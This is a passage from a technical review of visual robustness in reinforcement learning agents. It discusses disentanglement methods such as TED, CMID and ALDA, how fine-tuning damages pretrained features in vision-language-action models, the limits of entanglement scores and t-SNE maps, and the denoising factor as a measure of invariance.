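A high β can also make the model discard information the agent needs. In the room task, the decoder stopped redrawing the objects because they covered few pixels and contributed little to the first term. The same could happen to a small red ball on a large table. Higgins and colleagues fixed the problem by comparing features that another network computed from the original and redrawn images, rather than their pixels.

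The method also has a theoretical problem. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can learn a disentangled representation from independently drawn images alone, without further assumptions. Suppose two factors are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution. Their sum and difference are then also independent and Gaussian. An encoder that stores the sum and difference fits the images as well as one that stores the original factors, so there is no way to tell from the images which pair is the original.

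### Using the order of frames

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, took the missing information from time. Their method, TED, trains a classifier to decide whether two images come from consecutive moments. Some of the false pairs come from different episodes, which helps the encoder isolate factors that stay fixed within an episode, such as colour. Others come from distant moments of the same episode, which helps it isolate factors that move, such as the arm. For a pair of images x₁ and x₂, the classifier computes

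y = Σ_i [ |k_i z_i(x₁) + k′_i z_i(x₂) + b_i| − (k̄_i z_i(x₁) + b̄_i)² ] + c,

where z_i is the i-th feature and the other letters are learned constants. The formula compares each feature only with itself, so the classifier works best if each feature follows its own course through time. Training adds the classifier's error to the reinforcement learning loss, and the classifier is no longer needed afterwards.

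Dunion and colleagues trained agents on a narrow range of colours in simulated control tasks, then switched to colours outside that range. Agents trained with TED often kept their scores, and when they didn't, they recovered faster than agents trained with other methods. When TED was added to RAD, an augmentation method, the agents also beat agents trained with domain randomisation in many tasks, even though the domain randomisation had included the test colours.

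The team measured disentanglement with pairs of images that shared one factor, such as background colour, and differed in the others. They used a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the differences between the two images' features. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, with 1 as the maximum. The CURL method makes the features of two altered copies of an image match.

| Training method | Pole balancing | Finger spinning | Arm reaching |
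|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| RAD with TED | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| RAD with domain randomisation | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| CURL | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Randomised agents had the least separated features of the four, so any robustness they gained did not come from separation. CURL separated the factors better than TED in the finger task, but agents with TED recovered faster when the colours changed. The separation score is therefore a weak predictor of which method transfers best.

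### When factors go together

TED and DARLA assume that the factors vary independently. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), studied correlated factors. In their pole-balancing task, a cart with a long pole was blue in 95% of episodes and a cart with a short pole was green in 95%. The two pole lengths need different policies, so length is content and colour is a nuisance, but colour predicts length. An encoder that must produce independent features cannot represent colour and length separately, so it stores both in one feature. When a long pole appears on a green cart, the colour then disturbs the feature that the policy uses for length.

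Their method, CMID, minimises the conditional mutual information

I(z_n ; z_−n | c_n),

which is the information that the other features z_−n provide about feature n once c_n is known. Here c_n consists of the same feature's value in the previous frame and the agent's last action. If the previous frame has already revealed the pole's length, the cart's colour adds nothing. Separate features can therefore bring this quantity to zero even though colour and length are correlated.

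To estimate it, the method creates false vectors that keep feature n but take the other features from an image with a similar c_n. A second network learns to tell real vectors from false ones, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

After training, Dunion and colleagues reversed the correlation, so that most long-poled carts were green. The table shows the average returns, out of a possible 1,000, before any further training. The base method is SVEA, which trains on both clean and altered images.

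| Task | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walking | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Finger spinning | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Hopper standing | 686 | 624 | 826 |

Augmentation did not prevent the agent from relying on a misleading colour. CMID raised returns by an average of 77% across this test and another in which colour and shape became unrelated, but it also increased running time by 67%. Agents with CMID were still sensitive to colour, with returns ranging from 379 to 834 across 216 new colours in the pole task.

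### Returning to familiar values

Batra and Sukhatme's system, ALDA, uses no altered images. An encoder compresses each frame into 12 numbers, and a decoder redraws the frame from them. Each number has its own list of 12 stored values, and the network replaces the number with a weighted average of these values. The weights fall so steeply with distance that the closest value gets nearly all the weight.

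A network that represents each visual factor separately can correct one without changing the others. Suppose an unfamiliar background pushes the number for colour to 3, when its stored values lie between −1 and 1. The network replaces the 3 with the nearest stored value and leaves the numbers for the robot's joints unchanged. If each number mixed colour with joint angle, the same correction would also distort the angle.

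Batra and Sukhatme trained agents on four simulated control tasks and gave them two tests, one with extreme colours and one with a shaking camera and background videos. ALDA did better than every other method except SVEA with random overlays, which it matched in some cases. The overlays came from a large collection of photographs, which probably resembled the test scenes more closely than ALDA's training images did. When SVEA trained on mild colour changes instead, it did worse than ALDA on the colour test and equally well on the camera and video test, which severely reduced every method's performance.

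The reason ALDA works is less clear. Batra and Sukhatme also tried weighting the stored values much more evenly, so that each number became a blend of them instead of a single one, and the agents' robustness hardly changed. A blend still lies within the range of the stored values, so avoiding extreme values may matter more than recalling a particular one. They also had no numerical measure of disentanglement for these tasks, and relied on the observation that changing one number and redrawing the image usually changed one aspect of the robot, such as the angle of its torso.

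### The proof of weak disentanglement

Batra and Sukhatme also argue that augmentation achieves only part of what disentanglement does. They divide the sources of an image into a task-relevant set D and an irrelevant set E, much like the earlier split between s and ξ. Their theorem states that if the agent's value estimates are optimal and do not change with anything in E, then

cov(ŝ_i, ŝ_j | z_k) = 0 for every s_i in D, every s_j in E and every dimension z_k,

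where ŝ_i is the network's approximation of source s_i. In words, no single dimension can mix relevant and irrelevant sources. The proof is by contradiction. If a dimension did mix them, changing the table's colour would also change the network's estimate of the ball's position. The value estimate would then change, which the theorem has ruled out.

They call this weak disentanglement because it only separates D from E, or removes E. The ball's position and the arm's pose could still share dimensions.

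The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The sources are independent, and together they fully determine the image.
- The alterations affect only irrelevant sources.
- The value estimates are optimal and exactly invariant, whereas training with augmentation achieves this only approximately.
- A change in one dimension's estimate of a relevant source always changes the value estimate.

Value estimates can be perfectly invariant to a nuisance factor without even weak disentanglement, unless something prevents later layers from cancelling the nuisance. Suppose one dimension of the representation holds u + d and another holds u − d, where u is the ball's direction and d is the table's colour. Both dimensions mix content with nuisance, but a value estimate that uses only their sum, 2u, does not depend on colour.

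Batra and Sukhatme also conclude that augmentation needs data for every variation of the irrelevant sources. Six nuisance factors with ten values each would require a million combinations. In practice, agents seem to need far fewer, since the door-opening humanoid DoorMan did nearly as well with a tenth of the available materials as with all of them.

### Inheriting features from a pretrained encoder

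Engineers can avoid the search for factors by starting from an encoder pretrained on internet images. Most vision-language-action models begin this way, with a vision-language model that can already describe photographs taken in many kinds of lighting. Engineers then fine-tune this model on robot demonstrations, which show far fewer scenes.

This second step can damage the features. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, passed ordinary photographs through the encoders of two robot models, OpenVLA and π0, before and after fine-tuning. In t-SNE plots, the classes of object had lost their clear boundaries after it. The team proposed three remedies:

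- The model uses two copies of the encoder, one frozen and one trainable, and joins their outputs.
- It writes each movement as a string of digits, so that it can reuse what it knows about text.
- Half of each training batch consists of questions and captions about images instead of robot data.

The table shows average success rates, in percent, on four simulated tasks. The varied scenes had new backgrounds, lighting, table textures, distracting objects and camera positions.

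| Model | Familiar scenes | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| OpenVLA, digit strings and mixed data | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| OpenVLA, all three remedies | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| π0, ordinary fine-tuning | 62.6 | 53.2 |
| π0, all three remedies | 69.2 | 59.9 |

The frozen copy accounts for only 3.5 of the 24 percentage points that OpenVLA gained in varied scenes. Its effect is at least specific to visual change, since it added almost nothing in familiar scenes. Ordinary OpenVLA did better in the varied scenes than in the familiar ones, so fragile vision alone cannot explain its low scores.

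On a real robot, the three remedies raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 9% to 22% on five tasks with distracting objects, and π0's from 6% to 30%. They helped about as much on seven tasks without distractors, where OpenVLA rose from 12% to 27% and π0 from 11% to 30%. The remedies improved the policies overall, but these trials show little sign of an extra gain in robustness to distractors.

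Other work on preserving features reports smaller gains or uses a different method. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes only the early layers while the model trains on a broad collection of robot data, then trains every layer on the final task. This improved results by 3.7% on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the scenes of a standard set of robot tasks. Captions helped most among the image-and-text data that the team mixed in, probably because they describe objects, attributes and spatial relations in detail. *Actions as Language* (2025) traces the damage to the unfamiliar format of robot actions, which leads engineers to retrain the whole network. It rewrites the actions as ordinary sentences so that training a small set of added weights is enough.

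*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) suggests that fine-tuned models may have lost less of their ability to generalise than their failures imply. It attributes most of the drop in performance under new viewpoints and visual disturbances to a shift in the features that represent spatial layout. A small adjustment to the visual features, learned from one example, restored much of the performance. However, the example must come from the new setting, and designers will not have one if they cannot predict where the agent will work.

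### General features can lack fine detail

If fine-tuning damages pretrained features, an obvious solution is to freeze the whole encoder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, using a small 49-million-parameter policy with a DINOv2 encoder pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images. They kept the part that generates actions the same and changed only how they prepared the encoder. The table shows average success on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks. The last column shows how well a small network could predict the correct movements from the visual features, where 1 is perfect.

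| Encoder | Success (%) | Prediction of movements (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 77.2 | 0.24 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 97.0 | 0.81 |
| Same architecture, trained from random weights | 78.1 | 0.59 |

Frozen DINOv2 features did no better than features learned from scratch. Pretraining helped only when the encoder could then adapt to the robot. The kind of pretraining also mattered. With a different architecture, starting from weights trained to classify photographs gave 74.5%, compared with 82.1% from random weights. Recognising a cup doesn't require representing exactly where its rim is, but gripping it does.

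These findings are compatible with Grover's because the two teams tested different things. LIBERO's test scenes resemble its demonstrations, so Chen and colleagues measured precision in familiar scenes, not tolerance of new ones. Fine-tuning can add the detail that control requires while reducing the tolerance gained from broader data. Grover's pair of encoders is meant to keep both, but it slows the model. With all three remedies, OpenVLA took 2.3 seconds to choose an action instead of 1.5, and π0 took 1.7 instead of 0.7.

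This problem affected DARLA's frozen encoder less, since it had learned from images of the robot's own tasks. The evidence on freezing was still mixed. Letting the encoder change during policy learning made transfer worse with one reinforcement learning algorithm, but an agent trained with another did very well.

### Which factors, and who chooses them

A method that finds factors without labels may not find useful ones. Batra and Sukhatme acknowledge that a network could store the sky and the rest of the background as one factor or two, and that the images don't determine which is right. Raman (2025), in *Learning Disentangled Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Self-Supervised Learning*, adds that the right factors depend on the task, and that the agent's behaviour creates correlations between them. As a reaching agent improves, for example, its gripper spends more time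 near the ball, so the two positions become harder to separate statistically. Researchers therefore often specify the factors in advance, but then they have to choose which ones to use.

The robot's own body is one factor that engineers know. *DEAR* (Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba, 2024) splits the representation into two parts and trains one to predict the robot's outline in the image. A penalty on overlap pushes everything else into the other part. The team estimates that, in simulated tasks with changing video backgrounds, its agents needed at least 25% less experience than agents trained with a similar earlier method. This split is more reliable than an unsupervised one, but it does not separate content from nuisance. If the robot's task were to reach for a ball, the ball would end up in the same part as the table and the backdrop.

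### Does leftover nuisance information do harm?

Keeping the table's colour in a layer is harmless if the policy gives it no weight. Separation alone does not ensure this, because training with little variation in colour barely penalises that weight. Dunion and colleagues suggest that some agents trained with TED initially performed worse on new colours because their policies still gave colour some weight. The separated features helped those agents recover, because further training had to correct only the weights on colour. ALDA limits the effect of any such weight by keeping the colour feature within the range seen in training.

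Extra information can also make the useful part harder to select. Chen and colleagues' policy uses the written instruction to condense each camera view from 256 feature vectors to 48. When it kept all 256, average success fell from 97.0% to 83.2%. Most of the loss came from tasks in which the same scene could serve several goals, where success fell from 95.8% to 55.8%. A uniform penalty on the information in each of the 48 vectors, similar to DARLA's, reduced success on those tasks to 33.0%, because it also removed details needed to follow the instruction.

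## Do the entanglement scores show that randomised agents ignore appearance?

An agent trained on random visuals might ignore appearance, producing the same activations for a green table and a grey one, or it might recognise each visual setting and use a strategy suited to it. Dai and colleagues concluded that their robot arms ignore appearance, because activations for images from different test conditions mixed more in the layers of randomised agents. Slaoui and colleagues inferred that their pole-balancing agent had probably learned different policies for different backgrounds, because its activations formed separate groups by colour.

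An agent may also keep information about appearance but not use it to choose actions, and neither study's measurements of hidden layers could rule this out.

### Differences between the studies

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Dai and colleagues | Slaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reaching a ball with a robot arm | Balancing a pole on a cart |
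| Varied in training | Colour and texture of every surface except the ball | Background colour |
| Timing of changes | Every time step | Start of each episode |
| Algorithm | Proximal policy optimisation | Deep Q-learning |
| Memory | LSTM layer | Last three frames only |
| Conditions compared | Changes absent from training, such as noise | Background colours, mostly from the training range |
| Main comparison | Agents trained on plain visuals | Agents trained with an invariance penalty |

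How often the visuals change affects how easily an agent can specialise. A pole-balancing episode lasts up to 200 steps against a single colour, so the network can train on pink for a while and then on green. The robot-arm agents were shown a new combination of surfaces about seven times a second, and a network can hardly learn a separate strategy for each. Dai and colleagues also trained agents whose visuals changed only once per episode, but their table of scores omits them, so the effect of timing on the scores is unknown.

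The range of training colours also matters. The clearest separation in Slaoui's plots came from agents trained on two corners of the colour cube, one very dark and one very light. Together these corners make up only 1.6% of the cube, and the wide gap between them makes it easier to learn two policies. But the gap cannot fully explain the separation, because the randomised agent also separated pink from green after training on half the cube.

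That pole-balancing agent may have needed more training, since it finished with a lower score than the others after the same number of steps. The robot arms, however, trained until they almost always succeeded under their training visuals. If a network first learns the task and only later stops responding to colour, the pole-balancing agent's layers may have been measured too early.

The findings seem to conflict largely because they rest on different comparisons. In the pole task, colour affected a randomised agent's value estimates less than an ordinary agent's but more than a penalised agent's. Randomised agents therefore look fairly invariant when compared with ordinary agents, as in Dai's study, but sensitive to colour when compared with penalised agents.

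However, the value estimates do not show that the randomised agent used different policies. Deep Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated return, so if a pink background raises the estimates for "left" and "right" by the same amount, the agent's choice stays the same. The grid world shows more directly that randomised agents can specialise, since they sometimes took different routes under the two values of the irrelevant number. But specialising was unusually easy in that task, because there were only two visual settings and the agent received the setting as a number instead of having to find it in an image.

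### What the labels cover

Dai's scores measure how an agent's layers respond to unfamiliar kinds of change, so they do not directly test whether the agent ignores the colours that varied in its training. Each test condition starts from the simulator's plain visuals and makes one change, such as adding a yellow ball or dimming the light. No condition gives the table a new colour or texture. Most of Slaoui's plots do measure responses to familiar kinds of change.

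A low score would also be weak evidence that the agents had recognised noise and adapted to it, because they had never seen a noisy image and so had no opportunity to learn a strategy for noise. If noisy images form their own group in a layer, the most likely reason is that noise disturbs the activations.

Each score also combines all the conditions into one number, although mixing is not equally desirable in all of them. In the plots for the Jaco arm, for example, images from the moved camera mixed with ordinary ones, even though the agents usually failed in that test. Moving the camera shifts the ball within the image. If a layer processes the shifted view as an ordinary one, its activations will match those for an ordinary image with the ball somewhere else. This mixing raises the score even though the layer represents the ball in the wrong position.

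A separate score for each condition paired with ordinary images would show which changes the layers absorb.

### What the dependence on memory implies

Freezing the LSTM's memory lowered the success of randomised agents much more than that of agents trained on plain visuals. This could be read as supporting the idea that randomised agents recognise their surroundings and adapt, because an agent that adapts needs to remember what it has worked out. For example, if the lighting stayed the same throughout an episode, an agent could estimate the brightness from the first few frames and correct for it afterwards.

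In Dai's training, however, the colours in one frame could not be used to predict the colours in the next, so remembering them would not have helped the agent earn reward. Remembering the ball's position would have helped, because the ball stays in place and averaging estimates from several frames reduces the error. If each estimate is off by about 4 cm and the errors are independent, the average of four is off by only about 2 cm.

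This explanation is consistent with the agent as a whole ignoring appearance, but it is evidence against the early layers doing so. If the convolutional layers already gave the same output for every background, the LSTM layer would have no errors to average out. The scores for the Fetch agent with proprioception also count against the early layers ignoring appearance. Randomisation raised the score by 0.11 to 0.13 in each of the first three layers and by 0.70 in the LSTM layer, so most of the extra mixing appears in the layer that can combine information over time.

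The pole-balancing agent could not separate the pole from a changing background by comparing frames, because the three frames it saw at once all had the same colour. This difference alone might explain why its last hidden layer kept more information about colour.

The freezing test shows that the agents use their memory but not what they store in it. Dai and colleagues note that the agents' exact strategy is difficult to identify from such a test. Freezing also disturbs the network, and may disturb it more in agents whose memory normally varies more.

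### How much mixing the scores represent

The plots of the Jaco agents show seven conditions: ordinary visuals, two kinds of added object, dim light, noise, reflections and a moved camera. If the scores include equal numbers of samples from these seven conditions, complete mixing would give a score of about ln 7 = 1.95. The highest reported score, 1.37, is 70% of this. If the scores also include the test with an invisible arm, complete mixing would give about ln 8 = 2.08, and 1.37 is 66% of that.

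The table shows the LSTM scores on this scale, assuming seven conditions. None of the table's percentages appear in the paper. The last two columns give e^(−score), which is the geometric mean, over all images, of the probability that an image's randomly drawn neighbour comes from the same condition. If the conditions were completely mixed, this probability would be about 14%.

| Robot | Proprioception | Share of ceiling, plain training | Share of ceiling, randomised | Same-condition neighbour, plain training | Same-condition neighbour, randomised |
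|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 35% | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Fetch | Yes | 23% | 59% | 64% | 32% |
| Jaco | No | 35% | 38% | 51% | 48% |
| Jaco | Yes | 34% | 70% | 52% | 25% |

Even in the most mixed layer, an image's neighbour is nearly twice as likely to share its condition as it would be if the conditions were completely mixed. "Largely invariant" reasonably describes that agent's last layer, but not the randomised Jaco agent without proprioception, which barely differs from the same agent trained without randomisation.

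This scale depends on the temperature as well as the number of conditions. The ceiling applies only if the score is the minimum over all temperatures, and it is unclear whether it is, because both preprint versions state T = 0. All 32 scores are below ln 7, as minimisation would require, but scores at a fixed temperature could also be below it. If the temperature was fixed, the percentages in the table have no clear meaning.

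In their summary, Dai and colleagues also make the two trends sound more regular than they are. Entanglement does not always increase with depth. Besides the dips at the second convolutional layer, it stays at 0.45 across the last two layers of the plain Fetch agent with proprioception.

The other trend, higher scores after randomisation, is uneven. Five of the sixteen increases are smaller than 0.1, all in agents without proprioception. The average increase is 0.45 for agents with proprioception and 0.12 for those without. The sixteen comparisons are also not independent, because the scores for four layers of the same network are likely to rise or fall together. They come from four pairs of agent types, and if scores in each pair were equally likely to rise or fall, they would rise in all four pairs one time in sixteen.

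The paper reports how success rates varied between the five agents of each type, but not how the entanglement scores did. A difference of 0.05, such as the one between the two Jaco agents without proprioception, could easily be smaller than the variation between runs. The increases of about 0.7 in the LSTM layers of the agents with proprioception are much less likely to be due to chance.

### Scores computed from a map

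Frosst and colleagues define the score on raw inputs or hidden activations, and use t-SNE to draw accompanying pictures. Dai and colleagues instead computed their scores from two-dimensional t-SNE maps, though they write that the original work did the same.

The t-SNE method starts with the same neighbour probabilities p_ij as the entanglement score, but replaces the temperature T with 2σ_i², with a separate width σ_i for each point. It chooses these widths so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages p_ij and p_ji to get one similarity for each pair, up to a constant, and arranges the points on a plane so that their similarities there, which are proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), match the original ones as closely as possible.

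Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same t-SNE map can come from strongly or barely separated data. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart relative to their size, and 0 means almost no separation. For any clustered dataset, another dataset with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to 0 has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps.

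The proof adds a constant C to every squared distance. This multiplies every exponential in the formula for p_ij by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. Suppose all points in the same cluster are 1 apart and all points in different clusters are 2 apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20 and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015, but the t-SNE map need not change. The altered data may require many more dimensions, but the activations of a network layer often have hundreds or thousands.

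This result is less damaging to Dai's scores than it may appear, because adding a constant to every squared distance does not change their order. Each image keeps the same nearest neighbours, including any from other visual conditions. Bergam and colleagues emphasise this in their example with single-cell data, where the altered dataset has much weaker clusters but the same ranking of distances.

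The entanglement score also has this property. Adding C to every squared distance multiplies each of its exponentials by exp(−C/T), which cancels in the same way. Computing the score from the original activations would therefore show which images are neighbours but not how widely the conditions are separated. A layer in which dim images lie far from ordinary ones can have the same score as a layer in which they are only slightly farther from ordinary images than those are from each other. This separation matters because a later layer responds to the size of the differences.

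The t-SNE step can also distort the score by changing which points are neighbours. Bergam and colleagues show several ways this can happen:

- **Distant points can blend in.** In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions of greatest variation, kept most of them apart. If t-SNE did the same with unusual robot images, it would raise the entanglement score.
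- **Small changes can have large effects.** When 200 points were almost equally far from one another, changing the squared distances by about 1% produced completely different maps. Data with many dimensions is often close to this situation.
- **One point can hide the clusters.** A dataset of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions had two clear clusters on the map. Adding one point at the average position made the clusters disappear, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

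They designed many of these cases to make t-SNE fail, so the cases do not show that Dai's maps are wrong. Dim and noisy images stayed largely separate in those maps, so t-SNE had not blended everything together. The team also drew PCA maps of the same activations and could easily have checked the scores by computing them from those maps too.

The same caution applies to Slaoui's plots, which are evidence for the other side. They are also t-SNE maps, so a small difference in the activations could produce a clear gap between dark and light backgrounds. Slaoui's value estimates and the routes in the grid world don't depend on t-SNE.

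### Other explanations for the higher scores

An agent's success affects which images go into the score. Suppose a layer records only the arm's position. If a yellow ball draws the arm to the right, but the arm moves left in ordinary scenes, the layer's activations will form two groups. The score will then be low because the agent moved differently, even though the layer ignores appearance.

This could explain part of the difference between Dai's agents. Adding a yellow ball made the plain Jaco agent with proprioception fail often but hardly affected its randomised counterpart. The randomised agent's arm therefore probably followed much the same paths with and without the ball, while the plain agent's often did not. Failed trials also last the full 20 steps, whereas successful ones end when the arm reaches the target. If the scores used every frame, conditions in which an agent often failed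 would have contributed more images. A higher score may therefore partly reflect that the agent succeeded more often. Slaoui's main plots avoid this problem because they show the same situations in different colours, although a later plot uses separate episodes for each background.

Proprioception is another possible cause. The Jaco agent receives 18 numbers describing its joints, which enter at the fully connected layer and do not depend on the scene's appearance. A layer that relies heavily on these numbers will mix images from different conditions even if its visual input is not invariant. The invisible-arm test showed that the randomised Jaco agent with proprioception relied on its joint readings. Its fully connected layer scored 1.21, compared with 0.55 for the version without proprioception.

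However, joint readings alone do not raise the score. Among agents trained on plain visuals, those with proprioception scored lower in the fully connected layer than those without. In the randomised Jaco agent, the scores were also higher in the convolutional layers, which never receive the joint readings. More likely, randomisation taught this agent to use its joint readings for the arm and its camera mainly for the ball. That is a useful form of robustness, but the agent would be avoiding the difficult problem of recognising the arm in any colour.

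Without a score for content labels, it is also unclear what information the more mixed layers have kept. The randomised Jaco agent with proprioception has the highest score in the first convolutional layer, 0.65, but several filters in that layer appeared to be dead, meaning they hardly responded to any image. A layer with fewer working filters might mix conditions simply because it carries less information overall. However, the agent did worse when Dai and colleagues switched these filters off, so they were doing something useful. The agent also succeeded 99% of the time, so it can't have lost all information about the ball.

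A layer's score can rise without the layer responding less to appearance, for example if training makes it respond more strongly to the ball's position and leaves its response to colour unchanged.

Saliency maps give some evidence about what affects an agent's output, rather than what its layers contain. Dai and colleagues replaced one small circle of the image at a time with the same part of an average image, and measured how much the output changed. Among agents without proprioception, those trained on plain visuals responded to both the arm and added objects, while randomised agents responded to fewer parts of the scene. But most of the maps looked alike, and they did not reliably match behaviour. The map for the Fetch agent trained on plain visuals highlighted the added objects, yet the agent coped with them well.

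### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would show every agent exactly the same situations and change only the visuals. It could use Dai's simulated arms, trained in four ways: on plain visuals, on visuals randomised at every step, on visuals randomised once per episode, and with Slaoui's penalty. Each type would need several training runs, with and without an LSTM layer and proprioception. The test would work as follows:

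1. Record the arm's movements as it reaches for a ball in each of 80 positions.
2. Replay these movements with eight table colours and two slightly different backdrops, keeping the joint readings the same. Agents with an LSTM layer should see the whole sequence, so that their memories also have matching histories.
3. Take one frame from the same moment of each replay, which gives 1,280 images, and compute the scores from the original activations, minimised over temperature.
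4. Score each layer twice, with table colour and then ball position as the label, and report the variation between training runs.
5. Repeat the test with dim light, noise and other unfamiliar changes, comparing each one separately with ordinary images.

The maximum scores would be 2.08 for table colour and 4.45 for ball position, so the two scores should be compared as fractions of their maximums. Computing the same scores for an untrained network would show how much of the mixing comes from training.

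Scores alone would still not show whether the agent uses the colour information that remains. A linear probe could test whether a layer encodes the table's colour, and comparing the action probabilities could test whether colour affects behaviour. If the actions agree, researchers could also calculate how a layer's activations differ on average when the table is green rather than grey, add that difference to the activations for a grey table, and run the rest of the network to see whether the action changes.

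| Measurement | Discards colour | Keeps colour but does not use it | Uses a different strategy for each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with colour labels | Near the ceiling | High or low | Probably low |
| Score with position labels | Low | Low | Low if each combination forms its own group |
| Probe for table colour | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Effect of adding the colour difference | None, because there is almost no difference to add | Little or none | The action changes |

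For agents with an LSTM layer, researchers could also swap the memories of two replays with the same movements but different table colours. If the next action changes, the agent is using information about appearance stored in its memory. If the action changes only when the swapped memories come from replays with different ball positions, the agent is using its memory to track the ball.

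## Do measures of invariance predict robust behaviour?

Researchers measure invariance inside a network partly because they hope to predict how the agent will cope with new visuals. Testing a robot on every table and under every lamp is slow. A score computed from a few hundred images would be a faster substitute, provided that agents with better scores also fail less often. Dai and colleagues published both layer scores and success rates for the robot-arm agents, so we can make a first check of whether they do.

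### Layer scores beside success rates

The table orders each robot's agents by the entanglement score of their LSTM layer. Average success is the mean success rate across seven visual changes: an added yellow ball, blue ball or red cube, dim light, pixel noise, reflections and a moved camera. The paper does not report these averages, which were calculated from its success rates.

| Robot | Training visuals | Proprioception | LSTM score | Average success, seven changes | Success in dim light |
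|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Plain | Yes | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Fetch | Plain | No | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Fetch | Randomised | No | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Fetch | Randomised | Yes | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Jaco | Plain | Yes | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Jaco | Plain | No | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Jaco | Randomised | No | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Jaco | Randomised | Yes | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Among the Fetch agents, average success rises with the score. Among the Jaco agents, the one with by far the highest score also has the highest average success, while the other three are close together on both measures. Across all eight kinds of agent, the rank correlation between score and average success is 0.60, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. With only eight points, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

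The agreement varies widely between visual changes. The rank correlation is 0.96 with the red cube, but 0.35 in dim light and 0.18 with the moved camera. It is about 0 with pixel noise, mainly because noise hardly affected the Fetch agents, whatever their scores. The scores fail more clearly in dim light, where the two Jaco agents with the highest scores did worst. The most entangled agent did worse there than its counterpart trained on plain visuals, so an engineer choosing between them by score would have picked the wrong one.

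Scoring each visual change separately would not fully solve the problem. In the plots for the randomised Jaco agent with proprioception, activations for noisy and dim images were both separate from those for ordinary images, yet the agent succeeded in 90% of trials with noise and only 44% in dim light. Mixing doesn't guarantee success either, as the results with the moved camera show. A useful prediction of robustness therefore needs some information about how far a visual change moves the activations, what content they retain and how the policy uses it.

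### Comparing distances

Luo and colleagues proposed the denoising factor to measure directly how well an encoder filters out distractions. They start from images that the agent meets while acting, which they call anchors. For each anchor they produce positive examples, which show the same task state with different visuals, and negative examples, which are other images drawn at random from the agent's experience. Pos is the average distance between the representations of anchors and their positive examples, and Neg is the average distance between anchors and their negative examples. The factor is

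DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

A perfect encoder gives an anchor and its positive examples the same vector, so Pos is 0 and the factor is 1. If new visuals move the representation as far as switching to a random image does, the factor is 0. The team used 16 examples of each kind per anchor.

The earlier two-unit layer holds the ball's position as 0 or 3 and the table's colour as 0 (grey) or 1 (green). If all four combinations are equally common, redrawing the colour at random moves the representation by 0.5 on average, and switching to a random image moves it by 1.79. The denoising factor is therefore (1.79 − 0.5)/(1.79 + 0.5) = 0.56. It would be 0.94 if green were 0.1 instead of 1, and 0.08 if green were 10. The entanglement scores are the same for 0.1 and 1, so only the denoising factor reflects the size of the shift.

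A single number also covers the two failures that otherwise need two sets of labels. If an encoder reacts only to the visuals, Pos and Neg are equal and the factor is 0. If it returns the same vector for every input, both distances are 0 and the factor is undefined.

Partial collapse is harder to detect. Suppose an encoder records the arm's pose perfectly but records nothing about the ball. Changing the table's colour does not change its output, so Pos is 0, and different arm poses keep Neg above 0. Its factor is 1, the maximum, yet an agent that used this encoder could never find the ball. The factor can also be low when a policy is robust. In the version of the two-unit layer where green is 10, the factor is close to 0, but a policy that gives the colour unit no weight would still act perfectly.

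The factor also depends on which images the agent collects. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can inflate it by returning often to similar task states under varying noise. A narrow range of experience can also lower it. If the ball in the example is always on the left, negative examples differ from anchors only in colour, and the factor drops from 0.56 to 0 with no change in the encoder.

### The factor and the return

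Luo and colleagues compared seven training methods on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged body walk. In 20 tasks the agent received a list of numbers describing its state, with random numbers added as a distraction. In another 14 it received images with distracting backgrounds. They combined the tasks with different kinds and amounts of noise to get 370 configurations, and ran each with 5 or 12 random seeds.

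Five of the methods learn behavioural metrics. They include DBC and MICo, described earlier, and the newer SimSR and RAP. The other two, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DeepMDP, have no metric loss. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP adds losses for predicting the reward and the network's own next representation.

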